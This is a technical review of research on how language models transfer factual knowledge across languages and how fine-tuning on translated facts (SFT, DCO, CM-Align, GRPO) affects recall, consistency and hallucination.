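Larger models trained on ordinary web text do transfer some facts. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 7B, an open model trained mostly on English, on 1,197 facts in twelve languages at many points during about 1.7 trillion tokens of pretraining. The training data is public, so they also counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each fact. The model was much more likely to answer correctly when more documents mentioned both, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer.

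Some facts broke this pattern. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency that best separated facts the model recalled from those it did not. They then counted the correct answers to facts below that threshold:

| Language | Threshold (documents) | Correct answers below it, of 1,197 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 2,506 | 384 |
| Russian | 370 | 330 |
| Korean | 402 | 238 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 209 |
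| Greek | 483 | 190 |
| English | 108 | 7 |

Liu and colleagues attribute most of these answers to transfer from English, where the same facts were usually common. As evidence, they found that for infrequent facts, the model's representations of a question and its English version were more similar when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Most of the apparent transfer emerged early in pretraining, especially for languages with non-Latin scripts.

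The counts probably overstate transfer, though. A fact could appear in more than 3,000 Arabic documents and still fall below the threshold, which gives the model plenty of opportunity to learn it directly. Many of the correct answers also concerned continents and religions, which are often guessable because there are few possible answers. Liu and colleagues studied an existing model, so they could not remove the Arabic documents from its training data to see whether it would still answer correctly.

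Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, reduced the chance of direct learning by using books for which they found no published translations in the test languages. They machine-translated passages from 20 English-language novels into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the book and author for 69.4% of the passages. Guessing does not explain this result, because accuracy was close to zero for books published in 2024, which the models had probably never seen. OLMo, whose training data is reportedly only English, scored above 22% in five of the six languages.

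Much of this success seems to depend on names. Across all the models tested, average accuracy on the new translations was 36.5% when a passage included a character's name and 6.7% when the researchers masked it. In English, masking the name lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 33.6%, a much smaller relative loss. When GPT-4o had to supply the missing name, it succeeded for 6.3% of the new translations. A model that understands little of the surrounding Sesotho can still identify a book from a famous character's name. The models also replied in English, so they did not have to state anything in the other language.

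The successes and failures follow a fairly consistent pattern. Transfer is most likely when a fact is common in English and its names or answers look the same in both languages. It is least likely for an obscure fact in a language with a different script.

### What this means for fine-tuning

When a model keeps two languages as separate as Gaber and colleagues' models do, it should learn a fact it knows only in English like any unknown fact when fine-tuned on it in the other language. It would probably learn the fact slowly and, if the English results carry over, answer other questions in that language less accurately afterward. Its English answers might be mostly unaffected because the languages overlap so little, so a developer who tested the model only in English could miss the harm.

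By this reasoning, Tamil examples translated from English should carry a greater risk than Swahili ones, because even names have different tokens in Tamil than in English. In both languages, translations of little-known English facts should behave more like unknown facts than translations of famous ones do. Facts about the Ras Mbuni lighthouse would be unlikely to transfer, except for its date, 1884, because the digits are the same in all three languages. In one of Blum and colleagues' models, years transferred perfectly while cities did not.

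It is uncertain how often current models are this divided. Gaber and colleagues trained their small model on 7.2 billion tokens and their large one on 140 billion, a twelfth of what OLMo 7B had been trained on by the end of Liu and colleagues' study. They ran each condition once. They also made sure the training data never included both an English document and its Arabic translation, whereas the web contains many translated pages. Gemini 3 Flash's results on ECLeKTic suggest that it is much less divided. Nobody fine-tuned any of these scratch-trained models on English-only facts, so the predicted harm remains an inference.

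The separation might also be easier to overcome than it appears from the scores. In the two copies of English, matching tokens had almost unrelated embeddings, but the overall arrangement of the embeddings was similar. Gaber and colleagues found that a single linear transformation, fitted to 80% of the tokens, brought the remaining ones much closer to their counterparts. If the same holds for real languages, a model might need to learn only one general mapping between the languages during fine-tuning to make many English facts available in Swahili, instead of learning each fact again. Pretraining alone did not produce such a mapping, and nobody has tested whether a few thousand translated examples would be enough to teach it.

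## When the answer is present but unreliable

Large commercial models seem to share more knowledge across languages than the models in the scratch-training experiments. When asked the same question several times in a language other than the source language, they often give the right answer on some attempts and various wrong answers on others. A researcher who asks only once could classify such a fact as either known or unknown. If most English-only facts are like this, fine-tuning on them in Swahili would mainly strengthen answers the model already gives occasionally, which should increase hallucination less than teaching it new ones.

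*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that unreliable recall causes most of the cross-lingual gap. One of its examples, drawn from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi, is the question "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi but is often wrong in Hebrew.

If the model could not connect the Hebrew question with what it learned in Hindi, Piratla and colleagues would expect its guesses to fall anywhere between 1500 BC and 2024. They call this a biased error, because the guesses would not centre on the Hindi answer, 1992. If the model has the date but is less sure of it in Hebrew, its answers should scatter around 1992, perhaps by 30 years either way, which they call an unbiased error. They found that the model's answers in three languages other than Hindi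 varied widely but averaged close to 1992.

### The mixture model

To cover answers that are not numbers, Piratla and colleagues suppose that the model gives every possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The probabilities in the two languages are

$$\text{source: } \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_s z_s), \qquad \text{target: } \begin{cases}\operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_t z_s) & \text{if the error is unbiased,}\\ \operatorname{softmax}(\alpha_t z_b) & \text{if the error is biased.}\end{cases}$$

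Here $z_s$ is the list of scores in the source language, and a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the probability on the top answer. In the unbiased case, the target language has the same scores but a smaller $\alpha$, so the same answer stays on top with a lower probability. In the biased case, the target language has different scores, $z_b$, with a different answer on top. The aim of the study is to estimate $\pi$, the share of unbiased cases.

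An unbiased error can make the right answer rare but still leave it the most probable one. Suppose that a question has 1,000 possible answers, and that in English a model gives the right one 99% of the time and splits the other 1% evenly among the 999 wrong ones. If $\alpha$ is half as large in Swahili, the model gives the right answer 24% of the time. If $\alpha$ is a quarter as large, the model gives the right answer only 1.7% of the time, but that answer is still the most probable, because each wrong one comes up less than 0.1% of the time.

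As a researcher reduces the randomness, answers in the two languages agree more often if the error is unbiased, because the model settles on the same answer in both. If the error is biased, the model settles on a different answer in each language, and the answers agree less often.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, is the simplest way to reduce randomness, but it distorted the answers. At the default temperature, Gemini's answers to the Kreeda Bharti question averaged 1991.7 with a spread of 8.4 years, while at temperature zero it answered 1986 every time. Piratla and colleagues therefore kept the default temperature, collected ten answers to each question in each language and combined them.

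### Averaging ten answers

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek-R1 on ECLeKTic. A separate program converted each answer into an embedding that represented its meaning. For each question, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the source-language answers, did the same for the answers in the other eleven languages, and measured the distance between the two averages. This distance shrank steadily as they increased the number of answers from one to ten.

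Even correct answers in two languages have slightly different embeddings, because the wording differs. The researchers therefore measured the typical distance between correct answers and calculated a confidence band around it. They counted a question as unbiased if its distance fell within this band after ten answers. By this measure, about 90% of questions were unbiased.

They also used a version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in which each question's answer options are in a mix of languages. They compared how often the models chose each option in the original and mixed versions, and estimated that about 95% of the errors were unbiased.

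About 18% of the ECLeKTic questions ask for a year, so the researchers could check those answers without embeddings. When they combined ten answers, the accuracy gap between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models in this test. A model's answers in the two languages also matched more often when its source-language answers were more consistent, as the theory predicts for unbiased errors. However, popular facts could produce the same pattern, since a model may have learned them well in both languages.

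The paper's largest improvement, 12 points, came from a different method. The researchers put the question to the model once, together with translations into up to five other languages, none of them in the script of the source language. They compared this with asking the model to translate the question into English before answering. The table gives overall success on ECLeKTic in per cent:

| Model | Question alone | Model translates into English | Five translations supplied |
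|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 |

DeepSeek gained 12 points, while the other models gained about 4. DeepSeek did just as well when it only translated the question into English, so its improvement may have little to do with averaging. Its accuracy in the source language also rose, from 44.3% to 51.4%, so part of the gain was not cross-lingual.

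### Does closeness prove shared knowledge?

The 90% estimate measures agreement with the model's own source-language answer, which may be wrong. DeepSeek answered only 44.3% of the questions correctly in the source language. If 90% of its cases were unbiased, then on at least 45 of every 100 questions it gave a wrong answer in the source language and a similar answer in the other language, so it had no correct fact to recover.

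A model's answers can also be close to the right date because it knows the general subject. "Kreeda" is a Hindi word for sport, and a model that recognised only a modern Indian sports body might well guess dates in the late twentieth century. If its answers followed a bell curve around 1992 with a standard deviation of 8.4 years, about one in 21 would be exactly 1992, and about as many would be 1991. The average would be right even if the model had never stored the exact year. Comparing its answers with guesses from 1500 BC onwards is therefore too easy a test. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* shows how large this problem can be in a different test. Its English-Persian models seemed to transfer far more facts when the wrong options were chosen at random, because associating a Persian name with Iran was often enough to pick the right answer.

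The embeddings add further doubt because different answers to the same question can have similar embeddings, and averaging over eleven languages can hide one in which the model is consistently wrong. The MMLU estimate is also lenient about mismatches. Suppose a model chooses option A 60% of the time and option B 40% of the time in the original version, and the reverse in the mixed one. Its preferred answer has changed, but Piratla and colleagues count this as only 0.2 of a mismatch.

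Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that many wrong answers in a target language are unstable, and that asking repeatedly or adding translations often produces a better answer. They caution that the findings may not hold for languages poorly represented in the training data. In a separate analysis, they treated Hebrew and Indonesian as low-resource languages, although both have far more text online than Swahili. For questions transferred between the two, supplying five translations lowered overall success in four of six models, including GPT-5, whose rate fell from 46.6% to 31.0%.

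### Stored but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the passage or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task.

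To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and both directions. For example, they could ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, or which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had to be right more than half the time on all four questions.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it directly recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

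When allowed to reason before answering, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

Calderon and colleagues did not vary the language, so their percentages cannot be applied to facts a model knows only in English. They also define recall strictly, counting a model as failing if it answers in one direction but not the other. Still, their results show that a wrong answer from a very large model is weak evidence that it lacks the fact. A question in Swahili could fail to bring out a stored fact, just as a reversed question in English can.

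Small models store fewer facts than large ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the version with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Kaplan and colleagues ran their main fine-tuning experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which probably had not stored most unfamiliar facts at all. The proportions in GPT-5 may therefore not apply to a small open model fine-tuned in Swahili.

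Even so, small models do store some facts that they fail to recall in other languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested twelve open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They added the English name of the subject in brackets, so that a Japanese question about France contained both the Japanese name and "France". This raised the average accuracy of every model:

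| Model | Original question (%) | With the English name added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 56 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51 | 58 |

The English name does not state the answer, so the gains probably come from facts the model had already stored. The gains were largest in OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mostly on English text, and were generally larger for non-Latin scripts. An English name can also make guessing easier, for example by revealing a person's likely nationality. Piratla and colleagues found a similar effect in larger models. Writing names in their source-language form closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models on ECLeKTic.

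### Recovering answers through another language

If a fact is stored but hard to reach from one language, reasoning in another may help. Diskind and colleagues compared ways of reasoning across languages on ECLeKTic and on CLIKE, a set of more widely known facts that appear in Wikipedia in all the languages tested. One question, in Italian, asked where the Argentine Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his law degree. When the model reasoned in English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible but wrong guess. When it was free to reason in any language, it used Spanish and gave the right answer, the National University of La Plata.

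The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the language of the question | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| Thirteen such attempts, combined into one answer | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Reasoning in English | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| Thirteen such attempts, combined into one answer | 59.3 | 75.0 |

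For ECLeKTic, a model combined the thirteen answers after being told that the most common one might be wrong. For CLIKE, it took a majority vote.

The third row helps check whether most errors are unbiased. If the right answer were usually the most common one, a vote among thirteen attempts should beat a single attempt. On CLIKE, the vote did slightly worse, at 61.2% against 62.1%, although a different way of combining the answers reached 64.0%. At least one of the thirteen attempts was right for 76.1% of the questions, so the right answer appeared but lost the vote on about 15% of them.

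These cases fit neither half of the mixture model well. The model's most frequent answer is wrong, so the error is biased, but the right answer still appears in a minority of attempts. Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. Others may be facts that the model recalls only occasionally, and may recall more often when asked in another language.

On ECLeKTic, the model gave the right answer in at least one of thirteen attempts for 71.6% of the questions when it reasoned in the language of the question, and for 81.7% when it chose the language. Diskind and colleagues warn that such figures are optimistic because more attempts give the model more chances to be right by luck. Their tests covered 17 languages, including Hindi and Bengali but not Swahili or Tamil.

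### How often a test misses a faint fact

All this makes the label "unknown" less certain. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it never does so in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

SliCK, the English sorting method, takes 160 sampled answers, while Calderon and colleagues took eight per question. The table shows how often each number of samples would contain no correct answer:

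| Chance of a correct answer per attempt | No correct answer in 8 | No correct answer in 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 20% |
| 2% | 85% | 4% |
| 5% | 66% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 43% | almost never |

If a model recalls a fact once in a hundred attempts, 160 samples will miss it about a fifth of the time. Eight samples are enough to tell whether a model is usually right, but they often miss facts it rarely recalls. Aijaz and colleagues also took eight samples in their comparison of Arabic and English. A fact that a model gets right in 10% of attempts would fall below their 25% threshold about 81% of the time, so their unknown facts probably include many that SliCK would call known.

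Real samples are not independent. SliCK takes 16 answers from each of ten prompts, and a prompt that fails to bring out a fact may fail all 16 times. Suppose that only one prompt in ten can bring out a certain fact, and that it does so in 10% of attempts. The average chance of a correct answer is still 1%, but the probability of missing the fact is now

$$\left(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{16}\right)^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

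The test would miss such a fact 43% of the time instead of 20%. Using more prompts would help more than sampling more from the same ones.

More samples also produce more lucky guesses. A model that picks at random from 100 plausible years is right 1% of the time, so 160 independent samples would include at least one correct answer 80% of the time. A researcher could tell weak knowledge from luck by checking whether the right year comes up more often than equally plausible wrong ones.

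SliCK also collects ten greedy answers, which helps separate the two kinds of error. If the error is unbiased, the right answer is the most probable one, so greedy answers should usually be right even when sampled answers rarely are. SliCK would then label the fact HighlyKnown or MaybeKnown. If SliCK instead labels a fact Unknown in Swahili, it is more likely that the error is biased or that the model can hardly retrieve the fact at all. Greedy answers are not a perfect guide, as the answer "1986" for Kreeda Bharti shows. But the 90% estimate is most relevant to facts that a quick test labels unknown, and much less relevant to those that still look unknown after 170 answers.

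### What training on faint facts might do

If a model faintly knows many English-only facts in Swahili, training on them in Swahili may resemble training on MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown facts in English. This is an inference from the English results. It would be better for a developer if most of these facts were like MaybeKnown facts, which gave the best overall accuracy in English, than if they were like WeaklyKnown facts, which still did harm.

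In the earlier invented training set, translation into Swahili turned 24 of 100 facts from Known to Unknown, and predicted accuracy fell from 38.6% to 34.8%. If a more thorough test showed that the model faintly knew 12 of the 24 in Swahili, the Unknown share would be 48% instead of 60%, and the prediction would be

$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.52 - 8.3 \times 0.48 \approx 36.7.$$

This halves the predicted loss, but it probably overstates the improvement if most of the 12 are WeaklyKnown.

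Training could also affect facts outside the training set. Piratla and colleagues suggest further training to reduce the scatter in target languages, but they did not try it. In their model, this would mean raising $\alpha_t$. In the example with 1,000 possible answers, raising it from a quarter to half of the English value would increase the share of correct attempts from 1.7% to 24%. Where the top Swahili answer is wrong, the same change would make the model give that wrong answer more often. The net effect on hallucination would therefore depend on how many Swahili errors are unbiased.

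### Why small bilingual models look so different

The bilingual models that Gaber and colleagues trained from scratch kept facts almost completely separate by language. Sampling too few answers cannot explain this, because the test questions were multiple-choice. A model with even a slight preference for the right answers would score above chance over hundreds of such questions, even if it could never produce those answers unaided.

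The rarity of the invented facts and the smaller amount of training probably explain part of the difference. A commercial model may also have learned an ECLeKTic fact directly in the target language from pages outside Wikipedia. But direct learning does not seem to explain everything. Piratla and colleagues found that models could identify in almost every language which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across ECLeKTic, the number of languages in which a name appeared poorly predicted how many languages a model could answer in.

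Another possible explanation is that large models transfer some facts between languages only while answering. Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 can all reason before replying, so a model asked in Hebrew can translate the question, recall the fact in English or Hindi, and translate the answer back. It could do this even if it were as poor as the scratch-trained models at recalling the fact directly from the Hebrew question. The findings from large and small models would then both be right, because only the large models' results would include facts worked out by reasoning.

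A typical question-answering example in fine-tuning trains the model to answer immediately, without first reasoning in English. If the model can recall a fact in Swahili only by way of English, that fact could still act as an unknown one in such training. To predict the harm, researchers should therefore test the model with direct answers in Swahili. They could also train one copy of the model on direct answers and another on answers that first recall the fact in English, and see whether the second forgets less.

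## Training on the same facts in twelve languages

A translated training set usually mixes facts that a model knows in every language with facts that it knows in only some. *PolyFact* (Von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on such a mixture, using the same questions in twelve languages, and compared four training methods. It did not sort the facts by whether each model knew them, but it comes closer than any other experiment to showing what happens when a developer trains on translated facts.

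Their dataset, also called PolyFact, contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, covering 14 relations such as place of death, manufacturer and official language. Each fact appears as a multiple-choice question with four options in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Indonesian, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Swahili and Bengali. The researchers used 56,324 facts for training, 444 for validation and 2,039 for testing. They kept all twelve versions of a fact in the same group, so the models never trained on a test fact in any language.

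The language model Gemma 3 27B generated the questions, which needed a lot of cleaning. In the first version, a rule that ignored the question and picked whichever option was most often correct elsewhere scored 70%. The researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions about the same relation, which cut the rule's score to 29%, close to the 25% expected from chance. An AI reviewer found translation errors in 3.9% of the non-English test questions, and the researchers repaired those it confirmed. In Swahili, the reviewer often found names translated as ordinary nouns. Native speakers did not check the full set, so some errors probably remain.

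### What the models knew at the start

The two models are OLMo 2 7B, trained mostly on English, and Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on many languages. The table gives their accuracy on the test questions in seven of the languages, before and after supervised fine-tuning:

| Language | OLMo before (%) | OLMo after SFT (%) | Qwen before (%) | Qwen after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 | 75.4 |
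| Spanish | 56.9 | 65.7 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Russian | 36.7 | 39.2 | 48.5 | 53.2 |
| Swahili | 34.1 | 37.9 | 34.7 | 40.5 |
| Chinese | 28.0 | 30.4 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| Bengali | 26.1 | 26.7 | 33.1 | 37.9 |
| Arabic | 25.7 | 27.3 | 39.6 | 46.0 |

These figures give a rough idea of how many facts OLMo could identify in English but not in Swahili. If a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses at random among four options for the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, so

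$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

For OLMo, $k$ is about 68% in English and 12% in Swahili, so it can identify at least 55% of the facts in English but not in Swahili. For Qwen, the same calculation gives at least 45%. The training facts come from the same source as the test facts, so about half of the Swahili training examples were probably of this kind. But picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it, so testing with repeated open questions would give a slightly different set of English-only facts.

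### Four ways to train on the facts

All four methods used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trained once on the correct answer to each question in each of the twelve languages.

The second method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), does not use correct answers at all. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, designed it to make a model rank possible answers the same way in different languages. For a Swahili question $x_{\text{sw}}$ and its English version $x_{\text{en}}$, the method trains the model towards the probabilities

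$$\pi^*(y_{\text{sw}} \mid x_{\text{sw}}) \propto \rho(y_{\text{sw}} \mid x_{\text{sw}}) \cdot \rho(y_{\text{en}} \mid x_{\text{en}})^{\beta}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the model before training, $y_{\text{sw}}$ and $y_{\text{en}}$ are the same answer in the two languages, and $\beta$ controls how much the English probabilities count. Suppose that for the question about the Ras Mbuni lighthouse, the options 1884, 1902 and 1871 have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in English and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in Swahili. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.16, 0.05 and 0.03. Scaled to add up to 1, they become about 0.67, 0.21 and 0.12, so training changes the Swahili answer from 1902 to 1884. If the model were confidently wrong in English, the same training would change a correct Swahili answer to the wrong one.

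CM-Align, the third method, treats the model's own English answers as a guide. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, created it for mathematics, programming and general instructions. The model first answers each question many times in every language. The method selects the English answer that agrees best with the other English answers. In each of the other languages, it then finds the answer closest to this English one, $y_w$, and the answer furthest from it, $y_l$. Training favours the first over the second by lowering the loss

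$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the model before training, $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more probable relative to $y_l$ than it was before training. This technique is called direct preference optimization, and Zhang and colleagues add a second term that trains the model directly on $y_w$. If the model repeatedly hallucinates the same answer in English, CM-Align spreads that answer to the other languages.

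The fourth method is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model tries a question several times and learns from its better attempts. Von Rad and colleagues let the model make eight attempts at each fact. An attempt consists of twelve separate answers, one per language, and earns the reward

$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell + b.$$

The score $r_\ell$ for language $\ell$ is 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that is not among the four options. The bonus $b$ is 1 if all twelve answers are correct and 0 otherwise. An attempt with nine correct answers, two wrong options and one answer outside the list earns

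$$9 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 - 0.5 = 8.5.$$

An attempt with twelve correct answers earns 12 + 1 = 13. If the model made both attempts at the same fact, training would make the second attempt's answers more likely.

The researchers use "hallucination" to mean an answer outside the list of options, rather than a false answer stated as fact. The model loses half a point if it answers a Spanish question with "London" when the correct option is "Londres", but loses nothing if it picks the wrong city from the list. It also loses half a point for declining to answer, while a random guess among the options earns 0.25 on average. This reward therefore trains the model to guess when it does not know, and its rate of "hallucination" could fall even as it gives more false answers.

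GRPO ordinarily compares attempts within one language. Von Rad and colleagues pool the results from all twelve, which they say concentrates training on facts that the model answers inconsistently across languages. But if the method compares total rewards, the model learns only from differences between attempts. Suppose it always picks the right option in English and the same wrong option in Swahili. If its answers in the other ten languages don't vary between attempts either, all eight attempts receive the same total, and the model learns nothing from the fact, even though its answers differ across languages.

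When a model knows a fact only in English, GRPO can reinforce the correct Swahili answer only if the model gives it, though with four options the model will sometimes guess it. CM-Align has the same limitation because it also chooses among the model's own answers. SFT can teach the model an answer it never gives, and so can DCO if the answer is among the options.

### Results of the four methods

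The researchers tested the models on held-out PolyFact questions, KLAR and Global-MMLU. KLAR asks for facts without offering any options, in seven of the training languages and ten others, such as Korean, Dutch and Turkish. The prompt includes three worked examples, and the model's short answer must match the expected one. Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU test, has harder multiple-choice questions that often require reasoning.

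The table gives starting scores in per cent and changes in percentage points. "All twelve" is the share of PolyFact facts the model got right in every language. Where two numbers appear for PolyFact or Global-MMLU, the first is for higher-resource languages and the second is for the three the researchers class as low-resource (Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili). For KLAR, the first number is for training languages and the second is for the others.

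| Model and method | PolyFact accuracy | All twelve | KLAR | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo before training | 46.7 / 37.5 | 1.7 | 24.6 / 13.3 | 47.9 / 35.2 |
| SFT | +4.1 / +3.7 | +0.1 | +1.3 / −0.3 | +0.1 / −1.1 |
| DCO | +0.9 / +2.0 | +4.7 | +6.3 / +4.0 | +0.7 / −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +1.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 / +8.9 | −0.4 / −1.5 |
| GRPO | +2.7 / +1.4 | +0.2 | +8.4 / +5.9 | +0.6 / −0.1 |
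| Qwen before training | 54.2 / 42.3 | 5.3 | 47.7 / 35.8 | 68.6 / 50.1 |
| SFT | +6.9 / +5.8 | +3.4 | +2.8 / +4.1 | −1.3 / −2.9 |
| DCO | +5.2 / +5.8 | +6.5 | −0.6 / +0.1 | −0.4 / −0.5 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 / +1.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 / +3.2 | −2.0 / −3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 / +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 / +8.2 | −0.6 / −2.1 |

SFT raised accuracy most on questions in the training format, by about 4 points for OLMo and 6 to 7 for Qwen. On OLMo, it improved free-form recall much less than the other three methods did. On Qwen, it improved recall much less than GRPO did, but slightly more than CM-Align did in languages outside the training data. It also lowered Qwen's scores on Global-MMLU.

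DCO produced the largest gains in consistency, but some of the consistent answers were false. The share of facts for which OLMo chose the same wrong option in all twelve languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1%. DCO also lowered OLMo's accuracy on the English PolyFact questions from 75.6% to 71.9%. It did not improve Qwen's free-form recall on average, and accuracy on the Korean questions fell from 24.7% to 14.5%.

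For free-form recall, CM-Align worked best on OLMo, whose English is much stronger than its other languages, and GRPO worked best on Qwen. Both methods also helped in languages that were not in the training data. GRPO raised OLMo's accuracy by 12.6 points in Catalan and 11.5 in Dutch, but lowered it by 2.1 in Greek.

### Did supervised fine-tuning teach only the format?

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that SFT mostly taught OLMo the multiple-choice format, language by language, without giving it better access to its knowledge. They point to the small gain on KLAR and the flat consistency scores. They think SFT worked better on Qwen because its languages already shared more of their internal representations.

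SFT seems to have helped the models use facts they could already partly recall. They cannot have improved by memorizing the tested facts, since those were not in the training data. A general boost to guessing cannot explain the improvement either, because OLMo gained 8.8 points in Spanish but only 0.6 in Bengali, where it started near chance. The models may have learned the format, or recall itself may have become a little more reliable.

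The consistency scores are weaker evidence than they appear. OLMo started near chance in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Japanese, and stayed there after SFT. If it knew a fact in the other eight languages and guessed in these four, it would get all twelve right only

$$0.25^4 \approx 0.4\%$$

of the time. The share correct in all twelve languages could therefore hardly rise, even if SFT greatly improved the other eight. The researchers also used RankC, a measure of how similarly a model ranks the options in two languages, and SFT lowered it by 0.6 points on OLMo. But 38 of the 66 possible language pairs include at least one of the four weak languages. On Qwen, which started above chance everywhere, SFT raised both measures and improved free-form recall even in languages outside the training data.

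Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen 2.5 14B in an experiment on general knowledge in twelve languages. SFT raised the model's accuracy outside English by 6.7 points but its consistency by only 0.6. The pattern did not hold for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy outside English rose by 5.9 points and consistency by 4.3.

Much of the large gain from GRPO also came from format. In an appendix, von Rad and colleagues write that OLMo's most common failure on KLAR was an incoherent reply, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. Most of the improvement came from a drop in these replies. OLMo's free-form accuracy in English rose too, from 62.9% to 73.8%, although English questions require no transfer between languages. The difference between SFT and GRPO may therefore be largely one of format, since GRPO has the model write out its answers during training and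 penalizes stray ones.

Some evidence points to better access. The researchers examined which words each layer of OLMo favoured as it processed a question. In a Spanish example, the later layers ranked "London" highly but "Londres" poorly, so the model had found the answer but did not put it into Spanish. After GRPO, "Londres" overtook "London". The same happened in a Chinese example. These are only two cases, and the appendix reports that GRPO caused nearly as many wrong-language answers as it fixed. The researchers attribute many of the new errors to Wikidata, which often lists names in their English form even for other languages.

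The methods also differed in the amount of training. GRPO used up to 40,000 facts and sampled 96 answers for each (eight in each of twelve languages), while SFT went through the training set once. The paper does not report repeat runs, so chance may explain some or all of a difference of one or two points.

### Why PolyFact cannot measure the harm

Average accuracy can rise even when a model forgets facts. OLMo's Swahili score rose from about 696 correct answers to 772 out of 2,039, but that net gain of 76 could mean it gained 276 answers and lost 200. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem in English by testing facts the model knew before training and tracking each category of knowledge separately. Training only on firmly known facts seemed to make weakly known ones harder to recall, which an average could also hide. Von Rad and colleagues report neither accuracy on previously known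 facts nor separate results for each category of knowledge.

Even with the right measure, PolyFact might show little damage from SFT. In English, training on unknown facts did most of its harm after the model had fitted them, which usually took several epochs. The PolyFact models trained for one epoch and may have fitted few of the new facts, though the paper does not give their accuracy on the training questions. They also trained on each Swahili fact in eleven other languages, including English, in which they often knew it already. A developer who trains only on the Swahili versions could get a different result.

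The best hint of harm is that Qwen's Global-MMLU scores fell after SFT. Accuracy dropped in ten of the eleven languages the paper reports and did not change in Japanese. The largest drop was in Swahili, from 36.5% to 32.0%, or about 18 of 400 questions. Training on unknown facts could have caused this, but CM-Align lowered the averages slightly more than SFT did, even though it trained Qwen on the model's own answers instead of supplied ones. Global-MMLU also tests reasoning, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that Qwen forgot any facts.

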